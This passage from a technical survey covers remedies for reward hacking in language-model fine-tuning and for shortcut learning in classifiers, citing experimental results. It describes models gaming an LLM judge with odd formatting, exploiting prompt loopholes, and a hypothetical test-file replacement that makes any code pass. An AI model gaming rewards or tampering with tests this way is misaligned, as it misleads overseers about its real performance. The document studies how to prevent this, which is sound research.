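If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. An adapted version of one of their examples shows why this matters. Let quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive a random error with standard deviation 2, and all others receive an exact score. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never pushes average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give a limit of 0, but it should be 1, because the best of these mediocre outputs need the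 least luck.)

### A chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence penalises large changes in probability much more heavily than KL does:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)

When the programmer's exploit goes from 0.09% to 73% of outputs, it becomes about 810 times as common. KL divergence weights each such output by the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.7, while chi-squared divergence weights it by the ratio minus one, about 809.

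Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived the case for chi-squared from a definition of a reasonable proxy. The proxy reward must have a positive correlation c with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They count it as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. They then proved that

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²))

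where both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − c²)·χ²) standard deviations of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the true reward. If c is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1.5 standard deviations at a χ² of 4, the true reward has gained at least 0.375 standard deviations. With the same proxy gain at a χ² of 9, the bound is negative, so the true reward may not have risen at all.

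The same limit blocks the heavy-tailed trick if the reward has finite variance. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, any policy with an average gain of 15 has a χ² of at least 300, and the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats has a χ² of about 100 million.

Using the bound requires an estimate of c, which designers can get by scoring a sample of the reference policy's outputs with a judge they trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, in which the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

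Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, so it can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by the KL measure while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Computing occupancy measures directly is infeasible in a large environment, so they trained a separate network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its outputs.

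The table gives median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
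| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

Penalising occupancy instead of actions made a large difference for glucose, while replacing KL with chi-squared made only small differences anywhere. For the language model, the scores were 16.94 ± 0.07 and 16.81 ± 0.27, a gap well within the variation between runs. The occupancy rows are empty in that column because the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent for a model that gives one answer per prompt. They differ for an agent that takes many steps, such as a coding agent that edits files and runs tests, so the occupancy penalty looks most worth trying there.

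### Flat optima and the accuracy of the reward

All these penalties tie the policy to a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues instead try to keep the policy where the proxy reward is accurate, even if that is far from the reference model. They argue that an exploit often sits on a narrow peak of the proxy reward, where a slightly different output would score much lower. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score only when the answer has one odd kind of formatting.

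They measure accuracy with the preference loss, the loss used to train reward models. A reward model gives answers 1 and 2 the scores R₁ and R₂, and predicts that people will prefer answer 1 with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The preference loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer people chose.

The theory connects the gradient to this loss in three steps:

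1. A penalty on the size of the gradient steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change the reward.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy seldom produces two similar outputs with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar outputs have similar true rewards, each pair with very different proxy rewards is a pair that the proxy gets wrong, so fewer such pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

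The last step has an exact form. Suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between outputs, and that a fraction P of pairs lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. The proxy's preference loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this is about 0.02.

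The proof assumes that the policy's outputs lie in a continuous space and are normally distributed around a mean, with a fixed shape, and that the proxy reward is smooth. Text doesn't fit these assumptions, and choosing how to measure the distance between texts is a particular problem. "The answer is 56" and "The answer is 54" are almost the same text, but only one is correct. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead, though they acknowledge that the true reward in a reasoning task may still jump between right and wrong answers.

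Removing sharp errors leaves flat ones in place. Ackermann and colleagues note that their method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy reward has a flat but wrong optimum, though they hadn't observed such a case. It's easy to imagine one where a model replaces a test file with one that passes any code, so that many variations of the exploit would earn the same full reward. A reward model that gives slightly more for every extra sentence might also have no narrow peak to avoid.

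### The finite-difference algorithm

The penalty is (γ/2)·‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. Minimising the penalty directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network, so the algorithm estimates them from two ordinary gradients:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the proxy scores them.
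2. The program computes the gradient g₁ at the current weights φ.
3. It moves the weights temporarily to φ + ε·g₁, with ε = 0.001.
4. It computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same answers.
5. It restores the original weights and updates them with g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The two gradients differ greatly where the reward surface is both steep and strongly curved. Reusing the answers introduces a small bias, since the moved policy would have generated slightly different ones. Ackermann and colleagues found that generating new answers nearly doubled the running time and usually gave worse results. They also left the first and last layers out of the temporary move and capped the size of both gradients.

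In the mathematics experiments, the extra gradient lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so a whole step took only about 1% longer.

### Results with a language-model judge

In the experiment with the largest effect, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, which was given the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. They also trained with a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The table gives true accuracy in percent. The 0.5B (0.5-billion-weight) figures after training are averages over three runs, and the 1.5B figures have no stated spread.

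| Training method | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regulariser | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 |

Without a regulariser, the 1.5B model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Models trained this way fooled the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. In the 0.5B run, the size of the gradient rose as the hacking began, so it may serve as a warning sign, though not for a flat exploit.

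The runs with the checking program are close to a control, because a model can't make the program accept a wrong number. Gradient regularisation recovered most of the performance the 1.5B model had lost with the judge, reaching 67.8% compared with 75.7% for the checking program. The 0.5B model remained 15 percentage points below its own run with the checking program.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β in these runs, and the exploit-share example shows that β matters a great deal. They did tune every method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with a learned reward model. There, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 percentage points for the 0.5B and 1.5B models and 6.4 points for the 3B model, measured by how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. These gains are much smaller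 than the 12 to 17 points with the judge.

### Reference resets

A simpler way to reach flat optima is to replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, such as every 200 steps. In theory this should protect no better than a weaker KL penalty. Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), so k complete rounds with strength β have the same optimum as one round with strength β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.2 would bring the programmer's exploit to the same 73% as one round at β = 0.1.

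Ackermann and colleagues got a different result when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. Resets raised a Pythia 1B model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no constant β matched this. Lowering β in steps, so that each round had the same optimum as with resets, helped somewhat, but less than resets did.

They explain the gain by what happens during each round of training. The reward rises quickly and levels off. Only after that does the gradient shrink, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's preference loss fall with it, so the next round starts where the reward model is more accurate. This fits their theory but doesn't prove that the smaller gradient caused the improvement, since all three quantities fall together. They also suggest that each reset keeps the policy near a good region it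 has already found, which could help even if the theory about flatness is wrong.

Training with resets takes many more steps than a single round and doesn't always help. A Qwen 1.5B model scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. But on AlpacaFarm, resets beat gradient regularisation 42.4% to 40.2% in the one run with the most accurate reward model.

### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of each update instead of the size of the gradient. They had noticed that the main direction of the weight changes stays fairly constant in a clean run. The similarity between this direction at step 20 and at step 80 averaged around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run that learned an exploit, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity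 fell below 0.1 in some layers.

One method first trains the model briefly on clean examples with known answers. It then splits the change in each weight matrix into directions, ranks them by size, and keeps the largest few as trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of every gradient that lies outside the trusted directions and gives more weight to the larger of these directions. If the only trusted direction were (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) would become (3, 0).

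Deng and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, which let a Qwen2.5 3B model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Training method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra constraint | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
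| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. This may be the flat but wrong optimum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about, since exploiting a loophole in the prompt may not depend on exact wording. γ may also have been poorly tuned, because Deng and colleagues don't report searching for the best value.

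Projection did much better, but the table may overstate its benefit. The stated batch settings imply that two passes take roughly 190 steps, and the versions with five and ten directions stayed free of the exploit only until about step 200. The version with one direction didn't reach full exploitation within 400 steps, but it had less freedom to learn. The method also needs clean examples that teach the intended task, and it can't block an exploit that the trusted directions alone can produce. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

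### Discounting answers whose reward could change sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding how far to trust the reward for each answer separately. The method is for a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

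The reward model's last layer computes a score from a list of features h and weights w. Ono and colleagues calculate how far w would have to move to flip the sign of an answer's advantage A:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average list of features. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group's average features and the other at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training still reinforces the first answer, though less strongly, and makes the second less likely. In one experiment, Ono and colleagues set ε so that the method reversed the update for 40% of the answers in every batch.

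The calculation uses features that the reward model has already produced, so it adds almost no time. A step with Pythia 1B took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for ordinary training. Methods that estimate uncertainty from several reward models need more memory or smaller models.

On Reddit summaries, the method raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training reduced a Qwen 1.5B model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the method raised it to 48.6%. The method didn't help a Qwen model of the same size on the summaries, where its win rate was 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training. Ono and colleagues used the gold judge to choose the settings for every method, which designers can do only if they have a trusted judge of their own.

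The method also still needs a KL penalty. Ono and colleagues found that the gold reward collapsed with or without the method when β was 0.001. Their ordinary training used β = 0.01, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 and reached 62.2% with ordinary training on the same task, base model and gold judge. The two studies trained their own reward models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a well-tuned KL penalty may be a stronger competitor than the 21.0% implies.

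An exploit can still pass this test. If the reward model has thoroughly learned to favour long answers, a long, empty answer may have an advantage so large that no small change to w would reverse it.

### Results from small models

The evidence for these 2026 methods comes mostly from small models. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, Deng and colleagues trained a single 3B model, and Ono and colleagues used 1B to 3B models for their main comparisons.

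The results don't show a consistent trend with size, even within this range. On Reddit summaries, the gain from discounting unreliable answers shrank from 39 points for Pythia 1B to 1.3 points for Qwen 3B, where ordinary training already reached 89.9%. But on AlpacaFarm, the advantage of gradient regularisation over the KL penalty was largest for the biggest model. A larger policy may find exploits that a small one never produces, and a penalty on sharp peaks or unfamiliar directions could work better or worse against those. Designers of a large model should therefore compare any of these methods with a tuned KL penalty at the size they intend to use.

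## Changing the training data and inputs

Regularisers and KL penalties leave the training examples unchanged. When the fault is in the data, designers can change the examples so that the cue stops predicting the answer. The table shows four ways to do this for the bird classifier.

| Operation | For the bird classifier | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Cut out each bird and put it on plain grey | Designers can delete the cue both in training and in use |
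| Randomise the cue | Paste each bird onto a random background | Designers can edit the cue, but it will still be present in use |
| Add examples that contradict the cue | Photograph or create more seabirds inland | Counterexamples are rare but possible to collect or make |
| Balance the groups | Keep equal numbers of each combination of bird and background | Every combination already occurs, and the designers have labels for the cue |

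### Removing the cue

In 2015, Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches of a photograph, hoping that it would learn to recognise objects. Camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint coloured fringes that vary with the distance from the centre of the picture. Unexpectedly, the network could locate a patch from these fringes without recognising anything in it. As one remedy, the researchers dropped colour channels at random so that the network could no longer compare them, but this also removed colour that might have helped it to recognise objects.

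Removing a cue during training doesn't teach a model to ignore it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained one classifier on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds replaced by grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on test images with grey backgrounds but 75.2% on images with real backgrounds, barely better than the 73.8% of a classifier trained on the original data. A classifier trained on real backgrounds that were unrelated to the kind of bird reached 91.9%. Designers who remove a cue from the training data should also remove it from the inputs the model receives in use, or randomise it during training instead.

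### Randomising the cue

Randomising a cue keeps it in the picture but breaks its link with the answer. Colour jitter, for example, randomly shifts brightness and hue. Style transfer replaces a photograph's textures with those of another picture while keeping the shapes.

Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs relied heavily on texture, so in 2019 Geirhos and another group of colleagues applied style transfer to the whole dataset. They tested the networks on pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different objects. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified by shape in 21.4% of cases, compared with 81.4% for one trained on the restyled images. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 60.3%, so texture had provided a good deal of useful information.

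Training on both sets together kept accuracy at 74.6%, but the network classified by shape in only 34.7% of cases. Texture still predicted the answer in the ordinary half of the data, so using it helped reduce the training loss.

### A partial repair

A small regression shows how much a model still relies on the cue when designers randomise it in only some of the examples. The target y has variance 1. The intended feature u is y plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The cue s equals y except in a fraction q of the examples, where it is a random number with the same variance. The prediction is again ŷ = a·u + b·s.

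Least squares chooses the weights so that the remaining error is uncorrelated with either feature. That gives two equations:

2a + (1 − q)b = 1
(1 − q)a + b = 1 − q

Their solution, with r = 1 − q, is

a = (1 − r²) / (2 − r²), b = r / (2 − r²)

The table gives the weights and the average squared error, both on the altered training data and in use, where s is unrelated to y.

| Fraction broken, q | Weight on u | Weight on s | Error in training | Error in use |
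|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Breaking the cue in a tenth of the examples leaves three-quarters of the weight on it, and the model's error in use is still above 1, the error from always predicting zero. The designers have to break the cue in nearly a fifth of the examples to get below that. The training error rises each time they break the cue in more examples, so they can't use it to judge progress.

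The result depends on how reliable the intended feature is. If its noise had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the weight on the cue at q = 0.1 would be only 0.045. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough to keep the weight on the cue small when the intended features nearly determine the answer, but not when the cue adds information they lack.

Alavi found the same effect in simulations. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the model kept some weight on the cues that the edits randomised. Alavi recommends editing every input.

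### Balancing the groups

If the data already contain enough counterexamples, designers can balance the groups without editing any examples. They can keep every example in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The cue then appears equally often with every answer.

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest can discard nearly all the data. The four groups in Waterbirds contain 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images, 4,795 in total. A balanced subset keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of them, or 4.7%. (The order in which Kirichenko and colleagues list the groups implies that the smallest is landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues identify it as waterbirds on land, which fits the design because about 5% of each kind of bird then has the unusual background.) The same calculation reduces CelebA from 162,770 images to 5,548, and the six groups of MultiNLI from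 206,175 sentence pairs to 9,126.

Balanced subsets still work surprisingly well. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 85.6% on CelebA, but only from 65.9% to 68.9% on MultiNLI. A subset of 224 bird images was probably enough because the networks had already learned general features from much larger collections of photographs or text. It would hardly be enough to train a large network from scratch.

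Designers can also keep all the data and either show the rare examples more often or use a group-weighted loss. But a large network can memorise 56 rare images, and repeating them adds no new images of seabirds.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another form of balancing needs less computation because it leaves most of the network unchanged. In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to get a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the earlier layers had learned about the birds and that the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

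The classifier trained on the original Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with real backgrounds, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with grey at test time. For a classifier trained without any counterexamples, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

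1. Train the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest of the network to compute the features of a small, balanced set of images that it was not trained on.
3. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a lasso penalty so that many features get zero weight.
4. Repeat the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

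Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, higher in all three cases than that of a whole network trained on a balanced subset. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning, and retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

The method has worked well on networks with good pretraining. In Alavi's 2026 comparison, it reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on UrbanCars, compared with 74.1% and 20.0% for ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later version that doesn't need a balanced set, because it gives more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

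Retraining only the last layer fails if the earlier layers never learned the intended features. Alavi compared it with retraining the whole network, using the same kind of randomised edits for both. On bird photographs, with a pretrained network, worst-group accuracy was 95.7% after retraining the last layer and 98.2% after retraining the whole network. On small pictures of cats and dogs, with a network trained from scratch, it was 19.0% for the last layer and 71.3% for the whole network. The artificial cues had been so useful that this network had learned little about the animals.

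Medical images show a less obvious failure. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer re-training to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images to balance the groups.

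| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Among lesions without a patch, the share of cancers missed fell from 36% to 14%, but the share of false alarms rose from 6% to 22%. The retrained model also did much better with patches than without them, for both kinds of lesion, possibly because it had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. In that case the balanced data would have introduced a new cue, and the high scores on images with patches would mean little.

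Le and colleagues also found that some individual features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. A new last layer can raise or lower the weight of such a feature, but it can't separate the feature's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an edited copy of a training example. Designers can change the cue and keep the answer, as when they replace the sea behind a seabird with land. They can also make a small change that reverses the correct answer while leaving everything else, including the cue, unchanged. The cue then appears with both answers, so it no longer helps to predict either. Designers often use the second kind for text because they can make it without knowing what the cue is.

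Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such data can fail. Suppose one sentence describes two children eating pizza, and a second says that the two children are eating something. The second follows from the first. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, it no longer follows. The original and edited examples together teach the model that verbs matter. But they also make every other word look irrelevant, including "two", even though changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the answer.

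We can calculate this effect exactly in a linear model. Let the answer y be +1 or −1, and let each feature equal y times its strength, plus noise with variance 1. The squared strengths of the intended features add up to 1, and so do those of the cues. Editors change only some of the intended features, whose squared strengths add up to m, and move them to the average for the opposite answer. Least squares then gives zero weight to every feature they left unchanged, so the model ignores both the cues and the remaining intended features.

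Now compare the model with an ideal one that uses every intended feature and no cue. Once the cues stop working, the average squared difference between their predictions is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

Without any counterfactual examples, the difference is 1/6, because the model relies partly on the cues. Editing therefore makes things worse if m is below one half. With m = 0.25, for instance, the difference is 0.30 instead of 0.17. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their stated assumptions lead to one half.)

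Their experiments on real sentences show the same pattern. They sorted human edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. "Word swap" replaces a few words, "insertion" only adds words, and "phrase swap" replaces short phrases. The table gives accuracy on test examples made with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Negation |
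|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Word swap | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Insertion | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrase swap | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved performance on the same type of edit but reduced it on the other three. Training on phrase swaps worked better for unfamiliar edits, probably because phrase swaps cover a wider range of changes. On a set of yes-or-no questions, training on word swaps helped with every type of edit, so training on narrow edits isn't always harmful.

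Using more types of edit improved accuracy on sentences from other sources, even with the same number of examples. Adding more examples of the kind people had already written helped less. Counterfactual data gave better results than ordinary data with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but worse results with more. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had likewise found that counterfactual data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

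Counterfactual edits can even strengthen a cue. Editors often reversed an answer by adding a word such as "not", which made negation a better sign of contradiction. On sentences that contain a negation but no contradiction, the model's accuracy was 55.7% after training on counterfactual data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

Later work used software to produce more varied rewrites. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely than human editors had been asked to. Training on these rewrites worked better than training on the human edits in most tests on reviews from other sources. Alavi tested twelve types of automatic rewriting on pairs of sentences. Using all twelve gave 64.7% on a difficult test set, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and 62.8% for the best attempt to select the relevant types. When rewrites are easy to produce,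 using every available type may work better than trying to select the relevant ones.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

Li and colleagues named their paper after the game Whac-A-Mole because reducing a model's reliance on one misleading cue can make it perform worse where another cue misleads, as described in the section on diagnosis.

In the experiment described in that section, Alavi randomised the background in bird photographs that also had a watermark as a cue. Randomising the watermark instead had the same effect with the cues reversed. The middle columns of the table give accuracy on photographs where only that cue was misleading.

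| Cue randomised in training | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Each single repair was worth making, because the worst group improved far more than the other group lost. But the losses can be much larger. In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial cues to the pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on pictures where only the other four cues were misleading.

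Designers may not have to repair every cue. In Alavi's linear model, every group is classified correctly once the intended features outweigh the remaining cues combined. Suppose the intended features add 3 to the score for the right answer, while the background adds or subtracts 4 and the watermark adds or subtracts 2. Before any repair, the lowest score is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3. Randomising the background raises it to 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the watermark can stay. Randomising only the watermark would leave it negative, at 3 − 4 = −1. Starting with the cue that moves the score most therefore makes sense. In the bird photographs this was the background, and repairing it helped the worst group more.

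### Augmentation and distillation in medical images

Many designers use general-purpose augmentation, which alters training images at random without targeting a particular cue. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, researchers rarely compare remedies with similar ones, partly because they use different terms for the same problem. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) made such a comparison on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*.

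They added one of three artificial cues to the training images: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. In the hardest case, the cue agreed with the diagnosis every time. They compared ordinary training with four kinds of augmentation:

- Small rotations and horizontal flips.
- CutOut, which blanks out part of an image.
- MixUp, which blends two images and their labels.
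- CutMix, which replaces part of an image with a piece of another.

Their own method uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. A teacher network learns from a small set of images without the cue, here 20% of the original data. A student network then learns from the remaining images, which contain the cue. Small classifiers attached to several layers of each network predict the diagnosis from that layer's features. The student's loss is the usual cross-entropy plus the KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's at each of these layers.

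The table shows the difference in the share of diseased patients the model detects between images where the cue agrees with the diagnosis and images where it doesn't. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means detection depends entirely on the cue. The last row is a control run on data without the cue.

| Training method | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
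|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rotations and flips | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| CutOut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| MixUp | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| CutMix | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Distillation | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Control run | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

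CutMix worked fairly well against the squares, presumably because it sometimes removes a square or pastes one into an image with the other diagnosis. No augmentation worked against the noise. Blanking out or replacing part of the image leaves plenty of noise in the rest.

Distillation did best in every column, but unlike the augmentations, it used a set of images known to be free of the cue. Some of its success may come from having those images. Boland and colleagues also used standard settings for the competing methods rather than tuning them. On X-rays with a moving square, CutMix did about as well as distillation when the cue agreed with the diagnosis in only 75% of cases.

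The clean set can be small: a teacher trained on 5% of the skin images (56 images) still substantially reduced the student's reliance on the cue. Having the student imitate the teacher at several layers mattered more. With noisy X-rays, the difference in detection was 0.83 when the student imitated only the final diagnosis and 0.38 when it also imitated five earlier layers.

### Edits guided by attribution

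Attribution methods estimate which parts of an image a model's prediction depends on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use one to decide where to edit. For a photograph of a goose, the program works as follows:

1. It picks a class that the model finds similar, such as a coot.
2. It divides the photograph into regions and selects, one at a time, those whose removal does most to move the prediction from goose to coot.
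3. It fills the selected regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged versions of the photograph.
4. It keeps the edited photograph only if the model has become less sure of the goose but still recognises it.
5. It adds the photograph to the training data, still labelled as a goose.

The model then has to find other evidence for the same answer. CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, improved from 71.4% to 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object. A ResNet-101 gained much less, going from 36.8% to 38.4% on ImageNet-R and not improving on ImageNet. Training took 1.54 times as long as usual.

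Most of the gain with CLIP came from how the program filled the regions, and only a small part came from choosing them. Without the special filling, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 34.8%. Chen and colleagues don't report a run that filled randomly chosen regions in the same way, which would show how much the attribution contributes.

The method also doesn't distinguish cues from intended features. The program correctly blurs the water if the bird classifier depends on it, but it also blurs the beak if the classifier depends on that, and the model may then learn to rely more on the water. ImageNet-R tests whether a model can cope with unfamiliar styles, not whether it has stopped using a particular cue, so designers who use this method against a shortcut still need to measure the cue's treatment effect.

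### Costs and failures

Balancing requires someone to label the cue as well as the answer. Retraining the last layer reduces this work to a small set of examples. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all the competing methods also need such labels to choose their settings, even those that don't use them in training. Designers who already have the labels may as well train on some of them, provided they keep others for the acceptance test.

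Editing removes the need to label the cue, but mistakes in the edits can greatly reduce accuracy. Alavi simulated such mistakes by replacing the bird with one of the other kind while keeping the old label. When only the background was randomised, making 5% of the edits wrong in this way reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bird predicted the label less reliably, so the model relied more on the watermark. Randomising both the background and the watermark made the model more tolerant of these mistakes. Inspecting 50 examples of each type of edit was enough to catch this mistake, since all 50 were wrong.

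Edits made by image generators still work much less well than exact edits. On UrbanCars, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, while generated edits gave 72.0%. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. The cue there was gender, and changing gender without altering the rest of the face is harder than changing a background.

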